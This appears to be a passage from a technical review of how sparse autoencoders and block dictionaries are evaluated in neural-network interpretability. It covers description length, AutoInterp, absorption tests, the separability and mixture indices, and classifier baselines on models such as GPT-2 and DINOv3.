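Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed judging SAEs by the number of bits needed to send activations to someone else. The sender transmits the codes, plus the decoder that turns them back into activations. If $L_0$ of $D$ latents are active and each coefficient takes $B$ bits, one code needs at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

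bits. For a published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, this gives 1,405 bits per token at $B = 7$. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for that case, but they appear to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket, and their formula gives about 2,006. The SAE's code is the shortest either way, although it is also the only one of the three that loses information (it explains 93% of the variance).

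Among SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits and matched for test error, the sparsest dictionaries learned nearly whole digits, and the densest learned small fragments. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose atoms looked like pen strokes shared by several digits.

Fel and colleagues extended the idea to blocks. At a tolerated error $\delta$, the description length of an activation is

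$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

The terms cover the support, the code, the residual $r = x - \hat{x}$ and the dictionary, whose cost is shared among $N$ activations.

The support term is the number of bits needed to say which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active. Specifying 20 of 4,096 blocks takes about 179 bits, while specifying 120 of 24,576 atoms takes about 1,089, though both codes transmit 120 coefficients. That is 1.5 bits per coefficient for the blocks and 9.1 for the atoms. In a flat dictionary, 179 bits would be enough to specify only about 15 active atoms.

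This calculation treats every combination of atoms as equally likely. If the atoms of a flat dictionary always fired in the same groups of six, a better code could identify each active group, and the support would again take 179 bits. The extra 910 bits therefore come from allowing any combination of atoms, even if only a few combinations ever occur.

The code term depends on how much each coefficient varies:

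$$L_\delta(z) = \sum_g p_g \sum_{j=1}^{b} \frac{1}{2}\Big(\log_2\frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta}\Big)_+$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of activations on which block $g$ fires, $\sigma_{gj}^2$ is the variance of its code along principal direction $j$ when it fires, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. A direction whose variance is 16 times the tolerated error takes 2 bits each time the block fires, and a direction with less variance than the tolerated error takes none. (In practice, Fel and colleagues use a smoothed version of this formula.)

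The residual term applies the same formula, without the firing rates, to the reconstruction error in each direction of activation space. As blocks grow, the code term rises, but the residual term falls because a better reconstruction leaves less error to send.

The dictionary term is

$$\frac{1}{N}L(D) = \frac{G\,b\,(d-b)}{2N}\log_2 N$$

because $b(d-b)$ numbers specify a $b$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. For 4,096 blocks of three in 768 dimensions, shared among 100 million activations, it comes to only about 1.2 bits per activation.

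### The best block size on DINOv3

To choose the tolerated error, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3 activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear classifiers trained on the unrounded activations. Object classification and image labelling were almost unaffected until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an $R^2$ of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. They therefore focus on tolerated errors of 20% and 10% of the variance.

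These floors are less certain for a dictionary than for rounding. Rounding errors are spread over all activations, while a dictionary may reconstruct common features well and miss rare ones altogether. Two reconstructions that both have an $R^2$ of 0.8 can therefore affect a task differently. Running the same classifiers on the dictionaries' reconstructions would check this.

The sweep covered 96 settings for each of the three block designs, with up to 32,768 blocks and up to 64 of them active. At the 20% error level, the Grassmannian design needed fewer bits than the SAE at every dictionary width and sparsity. It needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four dimensions, and the best block size fell as the dictionary widened.

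The other designs gave less clear results. For the Vanilla design, the best block size was between one (an ordinary SAE) and three. Group Lasso tolerated the largest blocks but left more error to transmit. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and the grid of sizes is coarse, so they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

Each curve keeps $G$ and $k$ fixed, so the SAE and the block dictionaries have the same support term, which therefore can't explain the curve's shape. Larger blocks do better at first because the residual term falls faster than the code term rises. An SAE could also reduce its residual by activating more atoms, but it would need extra bits to identify them. A stricter comparison would match the number of atoms and the number of active coefficients. For example, it could compare 4,096 blocks of four, with eight blocks active,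 to an SAE with 16,384 atoms, 32 of them active. The sweep includes both settings. Their supports take about 81 and 330 bits respectively, so the SAE would need to save about 250 bits on the other terms to match the block dictionary's total.

### A short code can be hard to understand

Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that interpretability also requires *independent additivity*, meaning a reader can understand each feature separately and then combine the explanations. A block dictionary can satisfy this between blocks, but a reader has to interpret the coefficients within a block together. That is reasonable when the block represents the months as a ring, but not when it contains two unrelated concepts.

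Description length does not distinguish these cases. The code term uses only variances, so a ring and a round cloud of points with the same variances take the same number of bits to encode. Merging two concepts that usually occur together into one block can even shorten the description, because one label replaces two.

The measure can also favor splitting and absorption. In a toy example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, an SAE represents two on-off features either with one latent each or with three latents, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version always has fewer active latents on average. Suppose each feature is present on 10% of inputs and each latent has its own code. If the features are independent, two latents take 0.94 bits per input and three take 0.95, so description length slightly favors the unsplit version. If both features are present together on 8% of inputs,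 description length favors the split version, because two latents still take 0.94 bits and three take only 0.69.

Suppose a general feature is present on 10% of inputs and a specific one on 2%, always together with the general one. Coding their two latents separately takes 0.61 bits per input. With absorption, the general latent is inactive whenever the specific one is active, and separate coding takes 0.544 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues also describe a code for trees that sends the state of the child, here the specific latent, only when its parent is active. This code takes 0.541 bits without any absorption, so the apparent benefit of absorption came from coding the latents separately.

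### What AutoInterp measures in a block

Dalili and Mahdavi use only the length of a block's contribution for AutoInterp, so the judge has to predict when the block fires, but not which value it represents. A block for months could score perfectly with the explanation "names of months" even if its internal coordinates were in no order. Flat latents for single months could score just as well, although each also identifies the month.

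A block can score highly even if it responds to a mixture of concepts. Suppose 80% of a block's activations are on dates and 20% on prices, and the explanation mentions only dates. If half of the test sequences activate the block, a judge who follows the explanation correctly gets 90% right, which is higher than the average score of any method in the main GPT-2 comparison. A fairer test would add a second task, such as asking the judge to predict which of two activating sequences lies further along the block's main direction. It could compare the judge's accuracy on this task with its accuracy at identifying a month from several flat latents.

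### What absorption scores assume

The first-letter absorption test evaluates SASA's coefficients one at a time, so the result depends on the arbitrary basis inside each block. For example, suppose a two-dimensional block represents "starts with S" perfectly. If one atom points along the letter's direction, it accounts for the whole feature. If the two atoms lie at 45 degrees on either side of that direction, each contributes half. They fire together, so adding the second hardly improves the probe used to select the letter's main latents, and the test may select only one. The other then counts as an absorbing latent because it exceeds the thresholds for alignment (a cosine of 0.1) and contribution (40%). The block would get an absorption score of about 50% even though it represents the whole feature.

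The family absorption test avoids this problem by scoring a block's whole contribution, but it still represents each category with one probe direction. If the months form a ring, the direction that separates months from other words can be perpendicular to the ring's plane, so a block could do well on this test without containing the ring. Low family absorption shows that few units carry the category, but it doesn't show that one unit carries all its members.

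### Better detection or more coordinates?

Fel and colleagues' object-class test on DINOv3 fits a direction inside each block, which gives larger blocks an advantage even if their atoms are random. In 768 dimensions, the best of 32,768 random directions has a cosine of about 0.15 with a given class direction, while the best direction in 32,768 random blocks of four reaches about 0.18. A trained block could gain more, for example if it holds several dog breeds and the fit can choose a different direction for each.

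Using only the length of each block would make the test fairer, because every unit would then supply one number. So would sorting the SAE's latents into groups of four and fitting a direction inside each group. If the blocks still did better, their advantage would not come only from having more coordinates.

Dalili and Mahdavi's test of whether a unit identifies the members of a category comes closer to this, because it limits both methods to the same number of coefficients. In the dictionaries with 12,288 atoms and 120 active coefficients, up to six TopK latents reached 66.1% accuracy and one SASA block reached 78.2%. Up to 24 TopK latents reached 84.4%, which is better than the single block, but four SASA blocks reached 95.7%.

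However, the limits were not equally restrictive. With only 30 active coefficients, raising the limit from six latents to 24 did not change the accuracy of any of the three flat methods. This suggests that few latents fired on at least half of a category's examples, as required, so the flat methods may have used fewer coordinates than they were allowed.

### One feature or several correlated ones?

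A multi-dimensional block might hold several one-dimensional features that often occur together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give two criteria for distinguishing this case from a single multi-dimensional feature. They rotate and shift the coordinates of a candidate feature and divide them into two parts, $a$ and $b$. The feature is *separable* if some rotation makes the parts statistically independent. It is a *mixture* if it combines two sets of points that do not overlap, and $b$ is constant on one of them. A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift make it either separable or a mixture.

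Latitude and longitude could be separable, for example, while "breed of dog" could be a mixture in which each breed has its own direction. Real activations rarely satisfy either definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,c}\,\Pr\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

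The *separability index* $S$ is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reveals about the other, so a low $S$ means the feature is close to separable. The *mixture index* $M_\varepsilon$ is the largest share of the points that any one narrow band contains. A high $M_\varepsilon$ means the feature is often nearly constant in some direction.

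A ring is far from separable, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, whatever the rotation of the axes. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best band contains about 22% of the points on an evenly filled ring. Suppose instead that a block holds "animal" and "dog", and "dog" is present on a fifth of the inputs that mention animals. On the other four fifths, the block's contribution is zero along a direction perpendicular to "animal", so the mixture index is at least 80%.

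Engels and colleagues applied the tests to a group of GPT-2 latents for the days of the week. In the plane of the second and third principal components, the group had a lower mixture index and a higher separability index than typical groups, as expected for an irreducible feature.

The same tests could show which blocks hold one feature, but they work on two dimensions at a time, so a 16-dimensional block would need many projections. Separate concepts can also pass if they nearly always occur together and their strengths depend on each other in a way that no rotation removes. A concept such as location fails if its coordinates vary independently, though many people would call it one concept. The indices describe only how the data are distributed, so interventions are needed to show whether the model uses the coordinates together. Engels and colleagues report such interventions on Mistral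 7B and Llama 3 8B, in tasks that require adding days or months.

### Baselines to beat

Engels and colleagues found these rings without training a block dictionary. They linked pairs of atoms in a flat SAE if their cosine similarity exceeded a threshold, treated each connected set as a group, and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. They also tried spectral clustering, which uses the whole pattern of similarities. They found rings for days, months and years in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

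Atoms at opposite points on a ring are dissimilar, but linking them through their neighbours partly avoids this problem. With a similarity threshold of 0.5, seven or more evenly spaced atoms form an unbroken chain, while four stay separate. Feature splitting therefore makes regrouping easier, because it puts more atoms on the ring. A paper claiming that block training finds new structure should show that regrouping the atoms of a flat SAE of equal cost misses it.

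Tests on practical tasks also need a baseline that uses no dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with five ordinary methods trained on raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and checked whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the test score.

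With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Including SAEs also did not help when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, logistic regression on raw activations outperformed SAE classifiers on average when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

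These were flat SAEs, so the results do not show whether blocks would fail in the same way. The SAE classifiers improved as they used more latents, so the number of coordinates matters. But more coordinates can also bring in misleading cues. On two of three tasks with changed test inputs, keeping only the latent that a language model had ranked most relevant, instead of the top eight, raised test scores by 0.024 and 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1.

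A network with random weights provides another control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on such networks can get AutoInterp scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real language models. Block dictionaries could also be trained on random networks, to compare their AutoInterp scores, block rank and description length with those from trained networks. This control is particularly important for the smooth concept maps on DINOv3, because neighbouring patches of a photograph look alike and even an untrained network would probably give them similar activations.
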